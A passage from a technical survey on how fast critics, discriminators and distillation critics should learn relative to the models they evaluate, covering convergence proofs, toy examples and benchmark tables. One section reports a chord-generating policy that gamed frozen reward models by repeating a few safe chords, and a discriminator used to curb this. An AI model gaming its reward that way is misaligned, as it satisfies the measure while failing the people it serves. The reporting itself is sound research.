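| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | c/√t | 1/√t | Discounted cost, finitely many states | Independent draws | ε^(−2) |
| Chen and Zhao | c/√T, for a run of T steps | 1/√T | Average reward, possibly infinitely many states | One continuous trajectory | ε^(−2), apart from logarithms |

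Cutting ε to a tenth requires about 316 times as many samples under the first bound and about 100 times as many under the others. Olshevsky and Gharesifard explain why slowing the actor requires so many more samples. For gradient descent on a function with many hills and valleys, a step size of 1/T^u gives an error of about 1/T^u or 1/T^(1−u), whichever is larger. The best choice is u = 1/2, so an actor whose step size shrinks faster than this to give the critic time to adapt has a larger error.

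These proofs establish that, under their assumptions, the critic's lead does not need to grow forever. Their results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a growing lead slows real training. They also do not rule out a much faster critic. According to *Achieving ε^(−2) Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026), methods that train the critic in an inner loop before each policy update have also reached ε^(−2).

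### What the fixed-ratio proofs assume

All three analyses use a linear critic with bounded features and confine its weights to a bounded region. They also assume that the environment settles into a steady pattern at a uniform rate under every policy.

The most important assumption concerns exploration. Under every policy the actor might reach, the critic's average update must pull its weights towards their optimum at some minimum rate. Olshevsky and Gharesifard prove that this holds in a finite problem if the features are not redundant and every action keeps a minimum probability in every state. The guarantee can therefore weaken as the policy improves and puts nearly all its probability on its best actions. Olshevsky and Gharesifard's bound on the number of samples is proportional to 1/μ², where μ measures the strength of the pull, so halving μ quadruples the bound.

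Each of their samples also takes many simulation steps. Each critic update needs a state drawn from the policy's long-run distribution, which means simulating a path until it settles and keeping only the end. The actor needs a separate draw from a path averaging about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 when γ = 0.99. Chen and Zhao avoid this by learning from consecutive transitions, but doing so introduces the logarithmic factor.

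Chen and Zhao do not require the critic's lead over the actor to grow, but they need one assumption that Wu and colleagues do not. The long-run distribution of states must change smoothly with the policy, so that the critic's optimum does too. Random policy steps in opposite directions then shift the optimum by nearly opposite amounts. These shifts mostly cancel, so the critic only has to follow the systematic drift.

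Defenders of a fast critic can reply that c, the ratio of the actor's learning rate to the critic's, still has to be small. Chen and Zhao's proof works only when c is below a threshold that depends on problem constants engineers rarely know, such as the strength of exploration. *Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (2025) likewise calls c "a small positive constant". The proofs therefore require the critic's learning rate to be a sufficiently large constant multiple of the actor's, rather than a growing multiple, and they don't show that equal learning rates are safe.

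This is still closer to practice. Olshevsky and Gharesifard note that practitioners almost always give both learners small, constant rates and, as far as they know, never make the actor's rate decay faster than the critic's. DDPG's rates correspond to c = 0.1 and TD3's to c = 1, ignoring the actor updates that TD3 skips. It is unknown whether either value is below the threshold, and the theorems do not cover neural critics or replay buffers.

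A small gradient also does not guarantee a good policy. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* describes how to bound the gap to the best policy in problems where that gap is at most proportional to the size of the gradient. Bringing the gap below ε then requires the *squared* gradient to fall to about ε², so a method that needs ε^(−2) samples to bring the squared gradient below ε needs ε^(−4) to do the same for the gap. Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, reduced this to ε^(−3) by making both learning rates shrink like 1/k^(2/3) instead of the usual 1/k^(1/2).

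*Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* proves a stronger result for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. In this setting, ε^(−2) samples are enough to come within ε of the best policy.

### Scoring a policy with the previous policy's critic

*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Wang and Cui, 2026) uses a critic that is deliberately one batch out of date. The method divides a single trajectory into batches of T transitions and updates the policy after each batch. The critic fitted to one batch scores the next batch, which a newer policy generated.

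The critic's error enters the policy update in two places. It affects the baseline, the value that the algorithm subtracts from each return, but there it averages out to zero because the critic stays fixed during the batch. It also affects the estimate of the rewards that would have followed the end of the batch. The average weight on that estimate is

γ(1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ)T)

When returns are bootstrapped from the critic's value estimate at the end of a batch, the average discount on that estimate, with γ = 0.99, is about 0.63 for batches of 100 transitions and 0.10 for batches of 1,000. In long batches, real rewards make up most of the return, so an outdated critic does little harm. A critic therefore needs to follow the policy more closely when it supplies more of the policy's training signal. In DDPG and TD3 it supplies all of that signal, because the actor's gradient passes through the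 critic.

The policy gradient in this method may not reach zero. A longer batch reduces the error from cutting returns short, but some error can remain because the method weights all states equally instead of discounting later ones.

### Making the critic the slow learner

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, reverse the speeds. Borkar's theorem requires one learner to be much faster than the other, but either can take that role. Giving it to the critic imitates policy iteration. Giving it to the actor imitates value iteration, another classic method, which never fully evaluates any policy. It repeatedly applies

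V(s) ← the highest value of r + γV(s′) over all actions

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0 per step, and γ = 0.9. The best policy always takes the first action and is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Policy iteration starting from the second action evaluates it at 0, switches to the first and evaluates that at 10. Value iteration starting from V = 0 chooses the first action at once, but V rises gradually, to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and takes 22 rounds to get within about 1 of 10.

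In the reversed scheme, a fast actor finds the best action for the critic's current values, and a slow critic moves towards the result. In the example, the policy is optimal after one round, while the critic's estimate of its value is 9 too low. This is a very large tracking error by the usual definition, but it is harmless because the critic already ranks the actions correctly. The error disappears only as the critic reaches the final values.

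The proof covers problems with a separate value for each state and a separate preference θ for each state and action. The probability of taking an action is proportional to e^θ, and the algorithm keeps θ between −θ₀ and θ₀. This limit keeps the policy from becoming completely certain, so the algorithm converges to a policy that is only nearly optimal. A larger θ₀ brings it closer to optimal. With two actions and θ₀ = 5, the better action's probability can reach 99.995%. The separation can be mild here too. For example, the rates can be roughly 1/n for the critic and (log n)/n for the actor.

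Reversing the speeds has a drawback when the critic is linear. With a nearly fixed policy, learning its values is essentially a linear problem, which suits a linear critic. When the actor instantly picks the best action, the critic's problem becomes nonlinear, as in Q-learning. Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that this matters less now that most critics are nonlinear neural networks.

### What the reversed schemes achieved

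Bhatnagar and colleagues compared a faster critic with a faster actor on grid worlds, with 100 million steps per run and five runs each. Every learning rate shrank like 1/k^p, so a higher p means a smaller rate late in training. The value error is the distance from the critic's estimates to the optimal values.

| States | Critic's p, usual order | Critic's p, reversed | Value error, usual order | Value error, reversed | Average reward, usual order | Average reward, reversed |
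|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 80.9 | 21.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 370.1 | 155.5 | 88.7 | 88.8 |

The reversed scheme was much more accurate only in the three rows where its critic also had a smaller learning rate. Where the critics had the same rate, the errors were almost equal. Noise in the critic probably explains this pattern, since that noise grows with the square root of the learning rate. If the 1,000 states received equal shares of the updates, the critic's final rate with p = 0.75 was about a quarter of the rate with p = 0.55. That should halve the noise, and the error fell from about 80 to 41.

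The rewards hardly differed in any row, and Bhatnagar and colleagues see no clear winner. In another test, on a 10,000-state grid with linear function approximation, the reversed scheme and Q-learning did similarly well and both beat the usual order. With neural networks, all three methods performed about the same.

*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) gave the first finite-time bounds for the reversed scheme, using a linear critic. The number of samples needed grows as ε^(−(2+δ)), where ε bounds the critic's mean squared error and δ can be any small positive number. For example, learning rates of 1/t^0.5 for the actor and 1/t^0.51 for the critic give ε^(−2.08). If these rates start out equal, the actor's is only about 15% higher after a million updates. Changing the critic's exponent to 0.6 raises the requirement to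 about ε^(−3.3), so the bound is better when the reversal is smaller.

Panda and Bhatnagar keep some separation so that they can prove the algorithm stays stable and converges with probability one. They note that the single-timescale analyses bound average errors but do not prove this, and suggest that such a proof may be impossible because nothing ensures that the critic settles between policy changes. A year later, in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), they chose different learning rates and reached a sample complexity of ε^(−2), up to logarithmic factors, while keeping the timescales separate. Reversing the speeds can therefore match the exponent of the best single-timescale bounds.

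The experiments in the 2024 paper covered three small control tasks, with 10 runs of 10,000 steps each. The table gives average reward with its standard error:

| Method | Frozen Lake | Pendulum | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (fast actor) | 0.0063 ± 0.0034 | −6.30 ± 0.41 | −0.0084 ± 0.0001 |
| Usual order (fast critic) | 0.0036 ± 0.0027 | −6.45 ± 0.32 | −0.0090 ± 0.0002 |
| Single timescale | 0.0035 ± 0.0028 | −6.53 ± 0.42 | −0.0090 ± 0.0002 |
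| PPO, usual order | 0.0021 ± 0.0009 | −6.39 ± 0.38 | −0.0290 ± 0.0084 |
| PPO, reversed | 0.0019 ± 0.0005 | −6.44 ± 0.51 | −0.0337 ± 0.0018 |

The reversed scheme had the highest average on all three tasks, but only the Mountain Car difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty. With PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, reversing the speeds slightly lowered the average on every task. The order of the speeds made little difference on these tasks.

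### Training a deep critic without a target network

The single-timescale and reversed algorithms above also don't use target networks, but their critics are linear or tabular, and their data follow the current policy or otherwise satisfy the proofs' conditions. Olshevsky and Gharesifard warn that their critic's update can diverge even for a fixed policy if the samples come from the wrong distribution. Neither safeguard applies to deep critics that learn from a replay buffer, and on Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues saw value estimates diverge without a slowly updated target network.

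Removing the copy would be useful if something else could keep training stable. In the drift model from the previous section, removing it shortens the critic's lag from 20,800 updates to 1,000. It also saves memory. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) considers this important for robots with limited onboard computers.

An early approach was to change how DQN picks the highest value. DeepMellow, which Lee and colleagues describe among the alternatives to periodic copying, replaces the maximum with "Mellowmax", a smooth approximation:

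(1/ω) × log of the average of e^(ωQ) over all actions

In the TD3 section's example of two equally good actions with noisy estimates, the ordinary maximum was 0.5 too high on average, while Mellowmax with ω = 1 would be about 0.22 too high. With Mellowmax, the critic therefore adds less overestimation to its own training values. According to Lee and colleagues, DeepMellow learned faster without a target network than DQN did with one. DeepMellow's benefit depends on ω, since a large value brings back the ordinary maximum and a small one averages good actions with bad ones.

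Another method described by Lee and colleagues keeps an old copy but takes the training values from the current network, so new information can spread immediately. A penalty limits sudden changes by discouraging the current network's estimates from moving too far from the old copy's.

### Normalization in place of the old copy

CrossQ (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) is a version of SAC with no target network. Its critic uses batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature to a standard mean and spread across the batch. This is difficult in reinforcement learning because the critic evaluates both stored state-action pairs and next states paired with actions from the current actor. If the network normalizes these two groups separately, the same feature value can mean different things in the estimate and in its training target. CrossQ passes both groups through the critic in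 a single batch, so they share the same scale. This limits the kind of mismatch in feature size that made the one-weight critic diverge.

CrossQ matched or exceeded REDQ's sample efficiency on standard simulated-robot tasks while updating its two critics once per environment step, which amounts to 1% of REDQ's critic-network updates. CrossQ has no target network, but it also uses much wider critics, so its success does not come from removing the target network alone.

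Batch normalization was enough for CrossQ at one update per environment step, but the method had trouble at higher update-to-data ratios. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* reports that the critic's bias could explode and its weights kept growing at these ratios. The paper adds a second kind of normalization that holds the size of the weights constant.

PQN, which Gallici, Fellows and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes both the target network and the replay buffer from Q-learning. It applies layer normalization, which rescales the features within each input, and collects data from many copies of the environment in parallel. It also uses several steps of real reward in each training target, so the critic's estimates count for less. PQN trained up to 50 times faster than DQN, but much of that speed comes from running environments in parallel on a graphics processor, so it doesn't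 measure the benefit of removing the target network. PQN's stability also depends on fresh data, which is hard to collect outside a simulator.

Vincent and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025. As Kobayashi describes it, the current and target networks share every layer except the last, which saves memory and keeps the two from drifting apart. In a critic with 23 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, the last layer has 257 of about 72,000 weights, so less than 0.4% of the network is kept as an older copy. Changes to the shared features immediately affect the critic's training targets, and only the final weighting of those features lags behind. The scheme keeps some of the delay but cannot protect the critic from a sudden change in the shared layers.

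Kobayashi's own method is meant to make the critic less sensitive to bad training values. It passes both the estimate and the training value through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and in one version the critic learns from the difference between the two outputs. On a scale where the current estimate is 0, a training value of 1 gives a difference of 0.23 and a training value of 10 gives 0.50, so an error ten times as large has only about twice the effect on the critic. However, the critic also learns more slowly from large errors that are real.

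In simulated control tasks, this method learned more stably than the baselines, even when Kobayashi weakened its target networks and ensembles. The standard version still includes both.

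## How far ahead a discriminator should be

The single-timescale proofs show that a critic's lead over its actor can stay constant, but they cover linear critics in reinforcement learning. A similar result for games such as GAN training shows that a finite speed ratio is enough. In GANs, a larger lead is not always better, because a discriminator can become so accurate that the generator learns almost nothing from it. The actor-critic proofs do not cover this problem.

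### How large the ratio has to be

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, studied games in which one player changes x to lower a function f and the other changes y to raise it. In a GAN, x is the generator's weights, y is the discriminator's weights, and f is the value function V. They write τ for the learning rate of y divided by that of x, which is unrelated to the τ of Polyak averaging.

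A game with one number per player shows how the ratio matters:

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2

If x moves down its gradient and y moves up its own, τ times as fast, then

dx/dt = x − 2y

dy/dt = τ(2x − y)

Both players are at rest when x = y = 0. The matrix of coefficients, with rows (1, −2) and (2τ, −τ), determines whether they return there after a small push. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is 1 − τ, and its determinant is −τ + 4τ = 3τ. A linear system of two variables is stable when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. Since τ is positive, the determinant is too, so the origin is stable only for τ > 1. At equal speeds (τ = 1) the players circle the origin forever, and with a slower y (τ < 1) they move away from it.

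The learning rates themselves must also be small enough. With τ = 2, rates of 0.1 for x and 0.2 for y bring the players about 2% closer per update on average, while rates of 0.2 and 0.4 move them apart at about the same pace.

The origin is a local minimax point, which means that x = 0 is the best choice when y will respond to x. The best response to any x is y = 2x, which makes f equal to 1.5x², and this is lowest at x = 0. But the origin is not a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by moving alone. If y stays at 0, f is −x²/2, which x can lower by moving in either direction.

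Convergence with a fast evaluator can therefore depend on the evaluator continuing to learn. If y froze at the solution, x would follow dx/dt = x and move away from it. The example also satisfies the main conditions of the TTUR theorem, since y settles for every fixed x and the slow equation becomes dx/dt = −3x. The TTUR paper's title refers to convergence to a "local Nash equilibrium", but timescale separation does not achieve that in this example.

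*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) linked the points where this kind of training settles to local minimax points, but only in the limit of an infinitely fast second player. Fiez and Ratliff later proved that a finite ratio of the second player's learning rate to the first's is enough. For a resting point without degenerate second derivatives, there is a threshold ratio τ* above which the point is always stable if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Strict Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio, so the threshold matters only for the other minimax points.

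In a second theorem, Fiez and Ratliff proved that every resting point that is stable at equal speeds but is not a minimax point becomes unstable at some finite ratio. For example, f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2 gives a trace of τ − 2 and a determinant of 2τ, so the origin is stable for τ < 2 and unstable for τ > 2. At equal speeds, the players therefore converge to it. But when x = 0, f is y²/2, so y = 0 is the worst choice for the player who wants f to be high. In a GAN, this would be a discriminator stuck at its least accurate setting.

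Engineers cannot easily use these thresholds. The formula for τ* requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which is unknown during training, and the guarantee covers only starting points close to that equilibrium. Degenerate points are another problem. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) found in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that gradient methods can converge to minimax points in the non-degenerate case but often fail in general. A GAN with a perfect generator is a natural example of degeneracy because its best discriminator is flat.

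A penalty on the discriminator's gradient can remove this difficulty. Fiez and Ratliff proved that a GAN with such a penalty converges locally at any positive ratio, provided that the learning rates are small enough and a relaxed form of the assumption that the generator can match the data holds. The ratio then affects how fast the GAN converges but not whether the solution is stable. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, training the two networks at different speeds could still improve results, and the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

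### When a better discriminator teaches less

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked why generators get worse updates as their discriminators improve. Their explanation starts with the fact that a generator with 100 random inputs can fill a surface of at most 100 dimensions, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. Real photographs probably also lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise. Two such surfaces hardly ever overlap, apart from crossings too small to matter.

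The best discriminator is then perfect, and it is flat around almost every point of both surfaces, as in the mode collapse that Heusel and colleagues described. This is true even if the surfaces are very close together, so a good generator gets no more guidance than a poor one.

An imperfect discriminator gives some gradient, but only because of its error. Suppose its output and slope together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε everywhere, and M measures how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with the original GAN loss,

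size of the generator's gradient < M × ε/(1 − ε)

Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers this limit from about 0.11M to 0.001M. A smaller tracking error therefore leaves the generator with almost no gradient, whereas in the actor-critic proofs it led to a better policy gradient.

"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" describes an experiment in which a DCGAN was trained for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. The generator was then frozen, and a new discriminator was trained from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. During 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude.

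The alternative loss from the original GAN paper, which trains the generator to raise the average of log D, avoids vanishing gradients. But as the discriminator improved in the same experiment, the gradients became larger and noisier, and updates based on them visibly damaged the images. The exception was a generator that had already converged. Arjovsky and Bottou say the noise arises because this gradient divides the discriminator's slope by its output, and both are close to zero near the optimum. If the errors in the two were independent random noise, the ratio would have infinite variance, though they admit that full independence is too strong an assumption.

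In these experiments, the discriminator trains for thousands of updates against a fixed generator. At ordinary update ratios, the generator changes after every few discriminator updates, which keeps the discriminator from getting that far ahead. The result is a reason for caution about taking the fast-evaluator view to its limit, but it doesn't show that a lead of two or five updates is harmful.

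Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding random noise to both the real and generated images. The noise spreads out the two distributions so that they overlap, which gives the best discriminator a useful gradient.

### The Wasserstein reply

Arjovsky and colleagues changed what the evaluator measures. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of points is the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. It also equals

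the largest possible value of (average of f over real points − average of f over generated points)

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The critic of a Wasserstein GAN is a network trained to be this f.

"Wasserstein GAN" gives the example of two parallel lines, one real and one generated, a distance θ apart. With a perfect discriminator, the original GAN loss has the same value for every θ except 0, so it gives the generator no gradient to follow. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The paper concludes that engineers can and should train the critic, the network that estimates this distance, to its optimum. It also claims that this makes mode collapse impossible, because it attributes mode collapse to training the generator against a fixed discriminator.

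Even an optimal critic does not rank images by realism. Suppose the generated points lie at positions 0, 0 and 2 on a line and the real points at 1, 3 and 3. The best critic scores each point by its position, so the generated point at 2 scores higher than the real point at 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) makes the same observation and warns that a generator could learn the wrong thing by moving to where the critic's values are high. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives a case where the critic's highest values lie away from the real data.

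The critic's slope is still useful because, in the example, it pushes every generated point to the right, toward the real points. But a generator that kept following the same critic could eventually move past 3. A Wasserstein critic can safely be closer to its optimum than an ordinary discriminator, but it needs updating just as much.

### How near the critic gets to its optimum

The original Wasserstein GAN code usually ran five critic updates per generator update, but according to *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017), which followed that code, it ran 100 at each of the first 25 generator steps and again after every 500 steps. The first 25 steps therefore include 2,500 critic updates, but the later increases raise the long-run average only from 5 to about 5.2.

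Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether a critic could reach its optimum under much easier conditions. They trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 updates to tell apart two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Because the sets were finite, they could compute the true Wasserstein distance exactly, as 41.21. The critic's estimate was about a tenth of that after they corrected for its slope, which the penalty keeps only approximately at 1. In another test, a full GAN learned a pattern of eight clusters in two dimensions. At the end of training, the true distance was almost seven times the critic's estimate.

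If 300,000 updates against a fixed target are not enough for the critic to estimate the distance accurately, five updates against a moving target will not be enough either. However, the test measures the estimated distance, and the generator uses only the critic's gradient. The quality of the images suggests that this gradient can point in roughly the right direction even when the critic greatly underestimates the distance.

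Stanczuk and colleagues also tried a method that estimates the distance much more accurately, and it generated blurrier faces. But the method is accurate for the distance between small batches of images, not between the full distributions, so this result is not direct evidence against a near-optimal evaluator. A batch of blurry averages can be closer to a batch of real photographs than a second batch of real photographs is, because an average is fairly close to every photograph. They extrapolate that estimating the distance between two simple 20-dimensional distributions to within 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) had raised a similar objection, that a critic trained to convergence would overfit the training set.

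The Wasserstein argument for training the critic to its optimum has not really been tested. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute the success of Wasserstein GANs to the limit on the critic's slope, which keeps gradients usable however good or bad the critic is.

### From large GANs to diffusion distillation

Multiplying the ratio of discriminator to generator learning rates by the number of discriminator updates per generator update gives a crude measure of the discriminator's lead, since the networks have different shapes. The GAN schedules in the first section have fairly similar leads by this measure, despite looking different: 5 for the Wasserstein GAN, 4 for the Self-Attention GAN and 8 for BigGAN. None of these settings comes near training the discriminator to its optimum.

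Researchers have since used TTUR to train a different kind of image generator. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in dozens of steps, and distillation trains a faster student to do the same in one step or a few. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023), or DMD, compares two directions at each noised student image. A frozen teacher gives the direction that makes the image more probable among real images. A second diffusion model, trained on the student's outputs, gives the direction that makes the image more probable among those outputs. DMD updates the student using the first direction minus the second. Adding noise makes the distributions of real and student images overlap, much as Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed for GANs.

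The teacher never changes, but the second model has to follow the student, so it plays the part of the critic. A small example shows why its speed matters. Suppose real images have an average brightness of 0, the student's have an average of m, and both have the same bell-shaped spread of width 1. If the critic's estimate of the student's average is c, the two directions at brightness x are −x and −(x − c), and their difference is −c. The student's true brightness drops out, and it keeps getting darker for as long as c is positive:

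dm/dt = −c

dc/dt = k(m − c)

Here k is the critic's speed relative to the student's. If m and c both start at 1 and k = 1, the student overshoots to about −0.3 before it turns back. With k = 5 it doesn't overshoot, and the boundary is k = 4.

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) saw this behaviour in practice while developing DMD2, described in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*. The original method, DMD, had an extra loss that tied the student to particular images made by the teacher. Making those images for a large text-to-image model would have taken about 700 days on one A100 chip, more than four times the compute of their whole training run. When they removed the loss and updated the student and critic equally often, the average brightness of the student's images fluctuated without settling. They attributed this to the critic not tracking the student,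 so they gave the critic five updates per student update.

| Training on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | FID |
|---|---|
| Original DMD, with the extra loss | 2.62 |
| Without the extra loss | 3.48 |
| Without it, five critic updates per student update | 2.61 |
| The same, plus a GAN discriminator | 1.51 |
| GAN discriminator alone | 2.56 |
| GAN discriminator alone, with TTUR | 2.52 |

Faster tracking recovered all the quality lost by removing the extra loss. In a further comparison, five updates worked better than either a larger number or a fivefold learning rate. In the last two rows, the same change did almost nothing for an ordinary discriminator. One likely reason is that an error in DMD's critic directly affects the student's direction, as c does in the example, while a discriminator's slope can be useful well before the discriminator is accurate.

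### What the successors found

Engineers still use the ratio of five. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) updates the student once every five iterations to keep training stable. According to *SGMD* (2026), which distils video models, lower ratios cause the critic to fall behind, training to become unstable and the samples to lose consistency, while higher ratios avoid this but require more computation. The method is designed to let the critic follow the student with fewer updates.

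Some methods change the critic instead of its schedule. In *Trajectory-Regularized Distribution Distillation for One-Step Generation* (2026), the student serves as its own critic, and a theorem shows that any remaining estimation error enters the student's gradient. *DMAD* (2026) brings distillation back very close to a GAN by replacing the critic with a discriminator that classifies noised images. The discriminator can replace the critic because the slope of an ideal classifier's output gives the same difference between directions.

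The strongest evidence that speed alone is not enough comes from *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained diffusion models in seven sizes, from 33 million to 951 million weights, and combined them as teachers and critics. With the smallest student and critic, FID improved to 28.5 as the teacher grew to the fourth-largest size, but worsened to 40.2 with the second-largest teacher and to 247 with the largest, where training collapsed. When the critic grew along with the teacher, FID improved with every increase in size, from 34.0 to 21.4. Every collapse in the study involved a critic smaller than its teacher.

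Updating the small critic five times per student update sped up early training, but the small critic still settled at a much worse FID than a large one. Training the small critic on the student's outputs before distillation did not prevent collapse either. A frozen copy of a large teacher with a few trainable weights added gave better results, with less than 1% as many trainable weights as the small critic.

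Konda and Tsitsiklis's work on linear critics suggests an explanation. A critic that cannot represent what is needed to update the policy converges to the wrong answer, however fast it learns. A large pretrained network already contains detailed features of images, so a small adjustment may be enough for it to track the student. Wu and colleagues measured image quality, not tracking error, so this is an inference.

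*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) both reduces and adds lag. It occasionally freezes the student for a few iterations so that the critic can catch up. But it trains the student with a running average of the critic's weights, which is slightly out of date, to keep the student from following momentary fluctuations in the critic. Unlike a target network, this delayed copy trains the student directly. In the brightness example the copy could only add delay, so it makes sense only when the critic's noise is a bigger problem than its lag.

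### A discriminator that waits for the policy

Distillation gives the critic several updates for each student update. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, updating the policy more often than the discriminator. The policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which note comes next. After learning from existing songs, it trained with PPO to raise its scores from frozen reward models that rate how well chords fit a melody. It exploited these scores by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything.

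They added a discriminator D that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs, and a reward of −log(1 − D). A discriminator that is too strong gives the policy nothing to learn from, and one that keeps changing makes the reward unstable. They therefore updated the discriminator once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0. This threshold corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until it rated the policy's chords as more likely real than generated.

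This is nearly the opposite of the rule Shah and colleagues used on the pump task, where the actor waited until the critic was accurate. The discriminator got only 67 updates during 1,000 policy updates, 40 in the first phase and 27 in the second. However, its peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's. The two networks are similar in size, and each update of either consists of eight gradient steps. Multiplying the learning-rate ratio by the update ratio gives the discriminator a lead of about 12, larger than BigGAN's, so it was not necessarily slow even though it was updated rarely.

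The table shows results on melodies from the test set and from a collection the policy had not trained on. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the output.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
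| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New method without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New method | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Chords from the real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test set, the discriminator closed about four fifths of the diversity gap between the policy and real songs, with no loss of harmony. Over three training runs, diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The version without the discriminator still had a penalty for straying from a reference model, a common defence against exploitation, but the penalty was not enough to prevent it.

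Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. The new method had the highest average rating on all three questions, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and the musicians' sense of control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving "the same two chords". The user study supports the whole method more than the discriminator, because the musicians did not play with the version that lacked only the discriminator, and ReaLchords also had less training data and no bonus for varied output.

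It is also unclear whether the schedule mattered. The appendix varies the reward weights, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the discriminator's input, but not the schedule, so there is no comparison with a discriminator that runs at a fixed ratio throughout or updates every time. Replacing PPO with a related algorithm gave much the same benefit, with diversity rising from 16.9 to 26.6.

In another test, Wu and colleagues removed the fixed penalties for breaking musical and formatting rules. The policy began to produce invalid chord sequences that exploited the remaining rewards, even though the discriminator was still part of training. Updating the discriminator more often might have taught it to reject these sequences, or made it too strong for the policy to learn from.

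### Memory of old samples

Some GANs keep a buffer of images from earlier versions of the generator and train the discriminator on these along with new ones. Part of the discriminator's data is then out of date, but the effect is different from lag. If the generator stops and the discriminator keeps training, lag disappears, while the buffer's effect remains for as long as it contains old images.

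The generator from the first section made faces with glasses a third as often as they occur in the data, then caught up. Further training on its current images would lower the discriminator's score for these faces from 0.75 to the correct 0.5. But if half of the generated images come from a buffer filled before the generator caught up, the optimal score for that mix is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Extra updates bring the score down to 0.6 but no lower, so the generator keeps making faces with glasses more frequent even though their frequency is already correct.

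In return, a replay buffer protects against cycling. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes only cats. The best discriminator scores cats at 1/3 and dogs at 1, so the generator switches to dogs, the scores reverse, and it switches back. If the generated samples used to train the discriminator are instead half old cats and half newer dogs, both animals score 0.5 and nothing pushes the generator to switch. But nothing pushes a generator that makes only dogs to add cats, either. The mix of old and new samples matches the real data even though the current generator's output doesn't. This fits the failure of Pfau and Vinyals to get correct samples in the long run from a GAN with a replay buffer.

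DDPG avoids this problem by recomputing the training targets of old transitions, but in a GAN an old image keeps the label "generated" even after the generator has stopped making similar images.

Critics used in distillation also train on mixed data. A student that works in four steps produces rough images at the first step and finished ones at the last, and the critic usually learns from all of them together. In their study of distillation critics, Wu and colleagues gave the critic extra inputs identifying the step each image came from. FID fell from 13.91 to 11.77 with a medium-sized teacher and critic, and from 8.08 to 6.90 with large ones. With the large pair, extra inputs that were the same for every step lowered FID only to 7.95, so most of the gain came from letting the critic separate the sources. Labelling buffered images by age might help a discriminator in the same way, but the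 labels would add no information about the current generator beyond what the new images provide.

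## Whether an out-of-date evaluator is exploited

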